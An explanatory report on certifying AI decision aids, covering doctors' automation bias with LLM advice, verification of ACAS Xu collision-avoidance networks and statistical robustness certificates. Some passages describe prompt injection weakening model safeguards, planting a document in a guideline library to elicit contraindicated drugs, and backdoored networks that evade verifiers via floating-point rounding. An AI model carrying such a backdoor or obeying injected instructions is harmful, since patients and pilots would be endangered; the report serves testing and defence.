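Newer models are not always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injected instructions, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. These results do not measure medical advice, so a hospital can use them to choose which models to test, but not to replace testing.

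### What doctors do with wrong advice

Lee and colleagues' simulated conversations did not include a doctor who could have caught the thalidomide recommendation. Randomised experiments suggest that a doctor would catch some wrong advice, but far from all of it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

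That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice was still correct. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on each. Consulting the model was also voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants did so. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it clearly did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

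Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The table shows how often their ratings were correct.

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
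| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions in a row, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. That is a high error rate for a product in use. Rarer errors might do less total damage, but a radiologist who rarely sees one may stop looking for them.

Cusacovich and colleagues' experiment shows why such studies need a comparison group. Thirteen family doctors held 260 simulated consultations about difficult cases. They had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the Medsys product and 62.3 per cent without it. When the product's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time. Doctors who never saw it made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 per cent of the time. The suggestion could therefore account for only about 17 percentage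 points of the agreement, and even that difference may be due to chance.

Better presentation of the advice may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw a traffic light whose colour depended on how three other language models rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendation alone. This suggests the light could help with errors that differ between models. But if all the models relied on the same altered guideline, the light could be green for dangerous advice.

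There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not, and found no systematic difference. This is some evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It doesn't show how they would have responded to a dangerous recommendation, because the researchers did not plant any.

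### Measuring the doctor and the model together

Testing a language model alone and assuming that a doctor will catch some of its mistakes can give the wrong error rate for the two together, because the doctor may also fail to use its good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors' failure to benefit from the model's good advice is the reverse of automation bias.

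In an invented example, the harm from wrong advice depends on whether the doctor follows it. A doctor working alone gets 80 per cent of 1,000 cases right. With correct advice, the doctor is right 92 per cent of the time. With wrong advice, a doctor who disregards it is still right 80 per cent of the time, but one who tends to follow it is right only 20 per cent of the time, about the same as the inexperienced radiologists.

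| Correct decisions per 1,000 cases | Model right in 90% of cases | Model right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 800 | 800 |
| Doctor who disregards wrong advice | 908 | 872 |
| Doctor who tends to follow wrong advice | 848 | 632 |

A test of the model alone can measure how often it is right, but not how readily a doctor will follow it when it is wrong. A doctor who tends to follow wrong advice benefits only if the model is right in more than about 83 per cent of cases. A model could exceed that threshold in ordinary use but fall far below it after an attack or a bad update, and the same doctor would then do worse than with no model.

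### What a test could assert

No test can cover everything that someone might type, so a certification claim needs to define the set of questions it covers. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested eleven models on 690 clinical scenarios, some of them adversarial. Such scenarios help find weaknesses, but measuring the failure rate in ordinary use requires a random sample of real questions from a hospital. For attacks, the tester can report only who tried, what access they had, how many times they tried, and how often they succeeded.

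Testers also have to know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting a top-class model or a lesser one under the same name. Cusacovich and colleagues froze the Medsys product for their study, so their results apply to version 1.0.0. A hospital would need a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change.

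A truthful statement might read as follows, with invented numbers: "The assistant used model version A, prompt 14 and guideline library 9. In 2 of 3,000 medication questions drawn at random from four hospitals, it recommended a drug that the patient's record ruled out. Outside testers, who could add one document to the library and make 200 attempts per case, obtained such a recommendation in 6 of 50 cases. In a simulation with planted errors, 40 doctors using the assistant chose the right treatment in 61 per cent of the cases where its advice was wrong, compared with 78 per cent for similar doctors without it. These results no longer apply if the model, prompt or library changes."

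After an update, the hospital could put the same 3,000 questions to the old and new versions and examine every case where only the new one fails. If it finds none, such failures probably affect fewer than one in 1,000 similar questions. The attack tests need fresh attempts, because an attack that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

The experiment with doctors is the hardest part to repeat. The trial in Pakistan took eight weeks, and a supplier may release another model in that time. A hospital could reuse its earlier figures for how doctors respond to wrong advice and repeat only the model tests, but this assumes that the new model's mistakes are no more convincing than the old one's. A small trial with a few dozen planted errors could check that assumption before the hospital switches versions.

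## Proving the safety of aircraft collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is much easier to describe in numbers than medical advice. Each aircraft has a position, a heading and a speed, and simple equations predict where a turn will take it. The goal of keeping aircraft apart is also undisputed. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is therefore one of researchers' most popular test cases for formal verification.

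ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second while another aircraft, called the intruder, is nearby. It is decision support if a remote pilot decides whether to turn, and automatic decision-making if the autopilot carries out the advisories directly. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists its seven inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict" (no turn).

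Engineers originally calculated the best advisory for a vast number of situations and stored the results in a table. Because the table was so large, researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft share an altitude (nine values). It uses the other five inputs to score every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

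Engineers could check the table entry by entry, but a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, and there are far too many combinations to test. The 45 networks come from an early prototype, so a flaw in them is not evidence of a flaw in later versions of ACAS Xu.

### Turning a safety rule into a search

One well-known rule for these networks requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, can check this rule only if it is written in numbers. The condition becomes a range for each of the five inputs, such as a direction within a few degrees of straight ahead. The required turn becomes a comparison of scores, in which "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest. The verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input inside the ranges that breaks the rule. If it shows that none exists,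 it has proved the rule for every input in those ranges.

The search is difficult because of the network's ReLU units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If it were known which case applied to each unit, the whole network would reduce to one large weighted sum. The verifier could then look for a counterexample with linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities.

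A network with two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose it has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and calculates

*a* = ReLU(2*x*), *b* = ReLU(2*x* − 1), turn score = *a* − *b*

Suppose also that the score for "clear of conflict" is always 1.2. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so it always advises a turn if the turn score stays below 1.2.

A quick estimate looks at each unit separately. Since *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, the turn score cannot exceed 2 − 0 = 2. That limit is above 1.2, so the estimate proves nothing. It is too pessimistic, because *a* reaches 2 only when *x* is 1, and *b* is then 1 rather than 0. Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer:

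| *a* | *b* | Inputs | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | *x* up to 0 | 0 |
| Positive | Zero | *x* from 0 to 0.5 | 2*x*, so at most 1 |
| Zero | Positive | None | – |
| Positive | Positive | *x* above 0.5 | 2*x* − (2*x* − 1) = 1 |

The turn score never exceeds 1, which proves the rule. If the score for "clear of conflict" were 0.8 instead, the second row would give a counterexample, because at *x* = 0.45 the turn score is 0.9 and the network would advise no turn.

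Two units produce four cases, but the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network could produce 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using branch and bound, a method that makes better estimates first and splits into cases only where an estimate is inconclusive.

No known verification method is fast for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, with a proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle in a certain large class. The proof builds such puzzles out of ReLU units. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) equals 1 exactly when *x*₁ or *x*₂ is true. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025)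 points out that one component of the original proof fails to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, and supplies a replacement that does.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten rules for the ACAS Xu prototype and proved the straight-ahead rule for most of the networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

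### From one advisory to a whole flight

Each of these rules is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns a single run of a network. Even if every rule held, two aircraft could still collide, because an encounter lasts a minute or more and the system may change its advisory many times. A turn that is sensible at one moment can bring the aircraft into the intruder's path forty seconds later. To check a closed-loop property, which covers a sequence of runs, the verifier has to feed each advisory into the equations of motion, calculate the new positions and run the network again.

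Bak and Tran set out to prove that the prototype keeps aircraft apart in this closed-loop sense at every speed in its design range. That range is 100 to 1,200 feet per second (68 to 818 miles per hour) for the aircraft using the system and 0 to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, just outside the system's range.

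They made several assumptions in the system's favour. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The aircraft using the system also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensor data, and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Real flights are much messier, but these assumptions make the negative results stronger, because a collision under them can't be blamed on a bad sensor or a slow pilot.

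### Searching backwards from a collision

There are too many possible starting positions to follow each one forwards. Bak and Tran instead started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the last advisory, and whether their altitudes were converging. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
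2. For one cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been a second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and keep only the ones in which the system would really have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
4. Go back another second from the situations that remain, and repeat.
5. Stop when no situations remain, which proves that the collision can't happen, or when the aircraft are out of range of each other, which means that a complete encounter ends in this collision.

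The third step would be impossible with infinitely many situations. Bak and Tran therefore added a layer that rounds positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network, at first in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves a limited number of possible inputs, so the computer can run the network on each one that matters. The method needs no analysis of ReLU units, so it works for any type or size of network as long as there are few inputs.

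Rounding changes the system, however, so a collision in the rounded version may not happen in the original. Bak and Tran replayed each collision with the original networks. If the aircraft stayed apart, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They proved that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded version is safe or with a collision in the original.

### The collisions

The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail (speeds here in miles per hour):

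| Aircraft's speed | Intruder's speed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 759 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away |
| 78 | 750 | The aircraft was already moving clear, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path |
| 657 | 817 | The system apparently kept advising a right turn for a few seconds too long |
| 76 | 266 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

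Retraining the networks for a longer range may be a simple remedy for the first collision. The second is more worrying because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. A remote pilot with strong automation bias would have followed its advice and collided. Bak and Tran point out that designers often judge such systems by comparing how many near collisions occur in simulations with and without the system. A system can do very well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

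The speeds in the first two cases are rather extreme, since few small drones meet an aircraft flying at 750 miles per hour. But the speeds in the last case, 76 and 266 miles per hour, are ordinary for a drone and a propeller plane. The likely cause is also the sort of mistake a programmer could make. The system measures the intruder's direction as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees. When an intruder directly behind the aircraft moves slightly to one side, the angle jumps from one end of the scale to the other, even though their relative positions have barely changed.

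Random simulation would probably have missed this case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, with speeds and angles drawn at random from the whole design range. About 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision, but the slowest intruder in any of these flew at 632 miles per hour. Another 150 million simulations, in which the aircraft started at different altitudes, produced only about seven near collisions.

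### The speeds with a proof

Because many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran repeated the search with finer rounding and the aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (682 to 818 miles per hour). The search covered 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes and found no collision. When they changed the range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. Limiting the intruder to low speeds did not guarantee safety either.

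The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, not the original networks, so engineers would have to build the rounding into the product to benefit from it. It also covers only speeds that most drones never reach. The search measured the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second get 2,200 feet closer between measurements. The forbidden circle is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it without the search registering a near collision. Bak and Tran mention that existing methods could extend the analysis to the time between measurements, but the estimates would be more cautious.

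Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe at much lower speeds, but only for one pair, with the aircraft at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185 (136 and 126 miles per hour). The search took about a minute. An earlier team needed 227 hours of processor time to prove the same for a similar but simpler system, but their forward method could account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's proof leaves out.

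### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Open-loop verification has improved greatly since Reluplex. At the annual competition for neural network verifiers in July 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the rule holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent) by branch and bound on graphics cards. The table shows its results on a selection of networks, with the approximate number of adjustable settings in each:

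| Networks | Settings | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

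The number of settings is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Some of the 18 problems for the large photo classifier allow an attacker to change only one pixel, so they are not evidence that proofs now work for large image classifiers in general. The winner solved 38 of 60 difficult problems for classifiers that developers had trained to be provably robust.

The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to medical chatbots. One sorts medical questions and could be used to screen them before they reach a larger model. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box in the resulting 30-dimensional space that contains several rewordings of the sentence. The winner found counterexamples in 61 per cent of the boxes. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

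### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. Agate, an unfinished tool, received 955 penalties, partly because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The winning tool received one penalty, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that are hard to find.

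Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved problems, received none. Bak and his colleague Doug Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The result is impressive, but a certifier would need more than a good competition record before trusting any verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote its code.

The record is limited because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. A tool's report that a rule holds counts as correct unless someone produces a valid counterexample, even if another tool reports that the rule fails. SobolBox examines a sample of inputs and reports that a rule holds if the sampled outputs look safe. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, meaning they can be wrong, but the competition credited 204 of them.

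On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The designers had removed the problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and no tool found one in those that remained, so a program that always answered "the rule holds" would have scored as well as ACT. ACT may have a better method for these networks, although it received ten penalties elsewhere.

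The organisers tightened the checks on counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years, a counterexample's input could fall slightly outside the problem's limits, to allow for rounding. A tool might therefore refute a true rule about speeds up to 1,200 feet per second with an example at 1,200.00001. Now the input must lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with fixed software. If the output misses breaking the rule by 0.0001 or less, the tool keeps its points, but its example cannot overturn another tool's proof.

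Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require that whenever a tool reports that a rule holds, it also produces a proof that other software can check. This would greatly help certifiers, because a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than one that finds them.

### The program on the aircraft

Even a correct proof may not apply to the software that runs on the aircraft, because verifiers usually analyse a network in exact arithmetic, while computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. As a result, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first or uses the more precise 64-bit format.

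The order of operations can vary in practice. Graphics cards split long sums into pieces and add them in parallel, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to build networks with a hidden backdoor. They added to a classifier of handwritten digits a unit that calculates a sum like the one above. Depending on the computing environment, the unit's result either leaves the classifier unchanged or switches it to wrong answers. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another gave wrong answers on a graphics card when it received one image at a time, but behaved normally when it received ten.

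Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers whose developers claimed they accounted for rounding. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the most difficult of three backdoors that depend on the order of operations, though they all caught the easiest of those three. The verifiers had correctly analysed the network in exact arithmetic, but the program that would run rounds its results.

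These networks were deliberate traps, and the most difficult one never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a unit by accident. The result matters most when a certifier doesn't fully trust a network's supplier, because the supplier could know which verifier the certifier uses and what computer the aircraft carries.

Rounding can cause smaller faults without an attacker. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. It divides *x* by |*x*| + 1, and in exact arithmetic its output never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The difference will rarely change an advisory, but a proof that assumed the output never falls as *x* rises would contain a false step.

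One response is to verify the software itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short C programs, from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 settings. They knew in advance which programs were safe. On average, a tool gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 per cent and no conclusion for the rest, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time, so this approach is not yet ready for a system like ACAS Xu. However, most of the tools improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after the team released an earlier version of the test programs.

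Another option is to make the computer predictable. Szász and colleagues show that a common method of calculating bounds remains valid if the program always performs its operations in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This would be difficult in a data centre but seems realistic for an aircraft, where engineers choose the processor and can forbid parallel processing that changes the order. Bak and Tran's search avoids part of the problem because it runs the network instead of analysing a formula. For the full benefit, the search and the aircraft must use the same program on the same type of processor. Even then, rounding could affect the geometry that the search calculates along the way.

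### Which assumptions need their own tests

Bak and Tran's positive result would support a precise claim about the prototype. If the software rounds its inputs as specified and the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no encounter with an intruder in straight flight brings the two within 500 feet at any of the once-a-second checks. Somebody still has to check each condition by other means:

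| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The intruder flies straight at a constant speed | Simulations and flight tests with intruders that turn, climb and accelerate |
| The aircraft turns at once and at the exact rate | Measurements of pilots' reactions, radio delays and actual turns |
| The sensors are perfect | Sensor errors recorded in flight, including intruders that the sensors miss |
| Nothing happens between the checks | A further proof or much finer simulation |
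| The program matches the version in the proof | Comparison of outputs on the aircraft's own processor |
| Nobody falsifies the data | Attempts by outside testers to feed in false positions |

Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. If a remote pilot takes five seconds to respond, an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second travels 5,000 feet in that time, ten times the distance that the proof guarantees.

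Tests can also improve the proof. If remote pilots in a simulator nearly always respond within five seconds, engineers can repeat the analysis with every delay from zero to five seconds instead of assuming that pilots respond immediately. The earlier work on the simpler system has already allowed for pilot delay in this way. Covering more conditions makes the search larger and a proof harder to obtain. If pilots are slow and intruders can manoeuvre, there may be no proof, because an intruder that is faster than the aircraft and steers towards it can always force a collision, whatever the system advises.

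## A statistical certificate for an automatic braking system

An automatic emergency braking system uses a camera to detect pedestrians in the car's path and brakes when it detects one. It doesn't wait for the driver, so it isn't decision support, but a 2026 proposal for certifying such systems is useful here because it specifies how many failures a regulator should accept. The proposal relies on sampling because the networks that recognise pedestrians are much larger than the ACAS Xu networks that engineers can verify exactly.

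### An authority sets the limit

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) divide certification into two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the perturbation domain, such as glare up to a certain brightness. The developer then runs a statistical test that needs only black-box access. The system passes if the test's upper bound on its failure probability does not exceed the authority's limit.

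Levy and Perl argue that regulators ask for evidence of safety without saying how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can't calculate the acceptable level, because it is a value judgement. They compare choosing it to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting some accidents in return for faster travel. The best part of the proposal is setting the risk limit before the test. The FDA had no such binding limit when it cleared a sepsis flag that had missed its maker's own goal.

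Levy and Perl apply an aviation limit of one failure in a billion operating hours to the braking system. They divide this limit among failures caused by glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The developer multiplies the probability of failure under each disturbance by how often that disturbance occurs, and the products must add up to no more than the limit. For example, scratches alone would reach the limit if they affected one operating hour in 10,000 and the system failed in one of every 100,000 such hours.

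### How RoMA estimates failures it hasn't seen

The second stage uses two tools that Levy helped to develop. Levy and Katz (2021) introduced the first in *RoMA* (short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment). It tests one image at a time:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the image, each with a random disturbance within the permitted size.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label. This is the runner-up's confidence as long as the network gets the copy right.
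3. Check whether the 1,000 figures follow a bell curve, using the Anderson-Darling test, which pays particular attention to extreme values.
4. If they don't, reshape them with the Box-Cox transformation, which raises every figure to a suitable power or takes its logarithm, and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
5. Calculate how much of the fitted curve lies above a failure threshold, such as 60 per cent confidence in a wrong label.

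The last step gives a probability for failures that may never have occurred in the sample. Levy and Katz consider such failures too rare to count directly.

In the worked example, the confidence in a wrong label averages 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the image gets a robustness score of about 96 per cent.

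That score greatly overstates how reliable the network would be in a car. The confidences for all labels add up to 1, so the network always chooses a wrong label when that label's confidence is above 0.5, and about half of the fitted curve lies above 0.5. The network therefore misclassified about half of the copies. RoMA leaves out most of these errors because it counts only wrong answers with confidence above the threshold. The reasoning is that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when its confidence is low. A driver with one second to react probably couldn't act on such a warning, though a radiologist could.

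The bell curve is also a strong assumption, since fewer than 13 per cent of the 10,000 test photographs produced one before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA completed 82 to 90 per cent of its runs, depending on the experiment, and gave the other images no score.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method from single images to whole categories in *gRoMA*. The tool draws sample images from a category, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in that average. For *n* independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is too high by *t* or more is at most

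e^(−2*nt*²)

The demonstration used 100 images from each of ten categories, with a margin of five percentage points. Scores ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes. With *n* = 100 and *t* = 0.05, the formula gives e^(−0.5) = 0.61, so it guarantees only that the chance of a larger error is at most 61 per cent. The researchers reported a chance below 0.16 per cent for every category because they assumed that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average. They estimated that range from the sample, so a single type of image with a very low score could invalidate the bound. For a braking system, that could be an unusual type of pedestrian, which a certifier should worry about.

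### Comparison with exact answers

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, a program that divides all possible inputs into regions and measures what share of them break a rule. Exact Count finished on six small artificial networks:

| Network | Inputs that keep the rule, exact | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.12% | 79.24% |
| 2 | 44.56% | 45.56% |
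| 3 | 31.80% | 32.06% |
| 4 | 89.40% | 90.36% |
| 5 | 49.67% | 49.52% |
| 6 | 4.65% | 4.59% |

The estimates are accurate to within one percentage point, which is good for networks that fail on 10 to 95 per cent of inputs. But an error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as a failure limit of one in a billion. RoMA also overstated the network's safety in four of the six cases.

On the five ACAS Xu networks in the study, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours. RoMA produced estimates between 97.21 and 99.18 per cent in 10 to 15 minutes, but there was no exact answer to compare them with. Levy and Perl cite the study as showing agreement within 1 per cent on ACAS Xu networks, but the published results don't support that.

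The same study tested two versions of BERT, a fairly small language model, that classify sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers simulated typing errors by changing single letters, the confidence scores failed the bell curve test even after the transformation. The estimates, 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, were still close to the 94.61 and 93.84 per cent found by trying every possible letter change. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82 per cent of sentences with one version and 75 per cent with the other.

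Levy and Perl accept that RoMA can't support a formal certificate when the bell curve test fails. They suggest trying every input where possible, or choosing a neighbouring perturbation domain where the scores fit, such as similar words instead of typing errors. But the second option certifies the system against a different kind of perturbation. If the camera's scores fit a bell curve under electronic noise but not under glare, a certificate for noise doesn't show how reliably the system detects a pedestrian when the sun is low. Levy and Perl do want the certificate to flag what it leaves out.

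### How many trials show one failure in a billion?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The probability that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials to make such a lucky run no more than 1 per cent likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 4.6/*p*

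For *p* = 0.001, that is 4,603 trials, and for *p* = 10⁻⁹, about 4.6 billion. If one trial fails, the tester needs to run more.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more trials. To limit the error to *t* with the same confidence, e^(−2*nt*²) must be at most 0.01, which gives *n* ≥ ln(100) / (2*t*²) ≈ 2.3/*t*². Because *t* is squared, making it a thousand times smaller requires a million times as many trials.

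| Limit | Trials if none fails | Trials for a Hoeffding margin of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that tests 1,000 images a second would finish 4.6 billion trials in 53 days, but 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials would take it 73 million years. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality. They don't give the result, but they warn that the inequality is very conservative.

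The figure of 53 days is also misleading, because the trials have to be independent. If a developer makes 4.6 million disturbed copies of each of 1,000 photographs, the test contains only 1,000 independent street scenes. Even if no copy fails, the developer can conclude with 99 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one scene in 200 is a problem.

RoMA avoids the huge samples by assuming a bell curve. But a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 rarely reaches even four. The Anderson-Darling test therefore has no data from the part of the curve used to estimate such rare failures. Suppose the network has a flaw that affects one disturbed image in a million, while the rest fit the curve. A sample of 1,000 would miss the flaw 99.9 per cent of the time, and RoMA could then report a failure rate a thousand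 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow but catastrophic weakness would mean falsely certifying an unsafe system.

### Failures per hour and failures per image

The limit applies to an hour of driving, but RoMA calculates a probability for each disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If an error on a single image counted as a failure, the limit would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, and a failure-free test would need about 170 trillion images. Testing 1,000 images a second would take more than 5,000 years.

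That conversion is probably too strict, since a system that misses a pedestrian in one image may recognise the same person a tenth of a second later. But the developer can't assume that misses in successive images are independent, because the same glare may spoil twenty images in a row. Someone has to work out how many consecutive misses would delay braking too long, and test the system on sequences of images instead of single ones.

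It would be better to measure failures per encounter that requires emergency braking than per hour. If a driver has one such encounter every 1,000 hours, the limit of one failure in a billion hours becomes one in a million encounters, and demonstrating it takes 4.6 million encounters without a failure. Unnecessary braking would need a separate hourly limit.

Even with the right unit, the certificate wouldn't count errors on clear photographs, because Levy and Perl's procedure samples only photographs that the network already classifies correctly. The network in the *gRoMA* demonstration misclassified 6.3 per cent of its test images, and these had no effect on its scores. A pedestrian detector could miss 63 people in every 1,000 clear photographs and still pass. The certificate would need a separate limit on such errors.

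Levy and Perl call the braking system a proof of concept, but they took no measurements. Their case study describes how a developer would choose disturbances, sample images and calculate a bound, without naming a network or giving a sample size, a score or a number of failures. Their conclusion that the framework produces a "concrete, auditable certificate" is therefore overstated. They list a test on a deployed system among their priorities for future work.

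### Why engineers doubted such tests in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would still be 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. For one program whose failure rate fell with each fix, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

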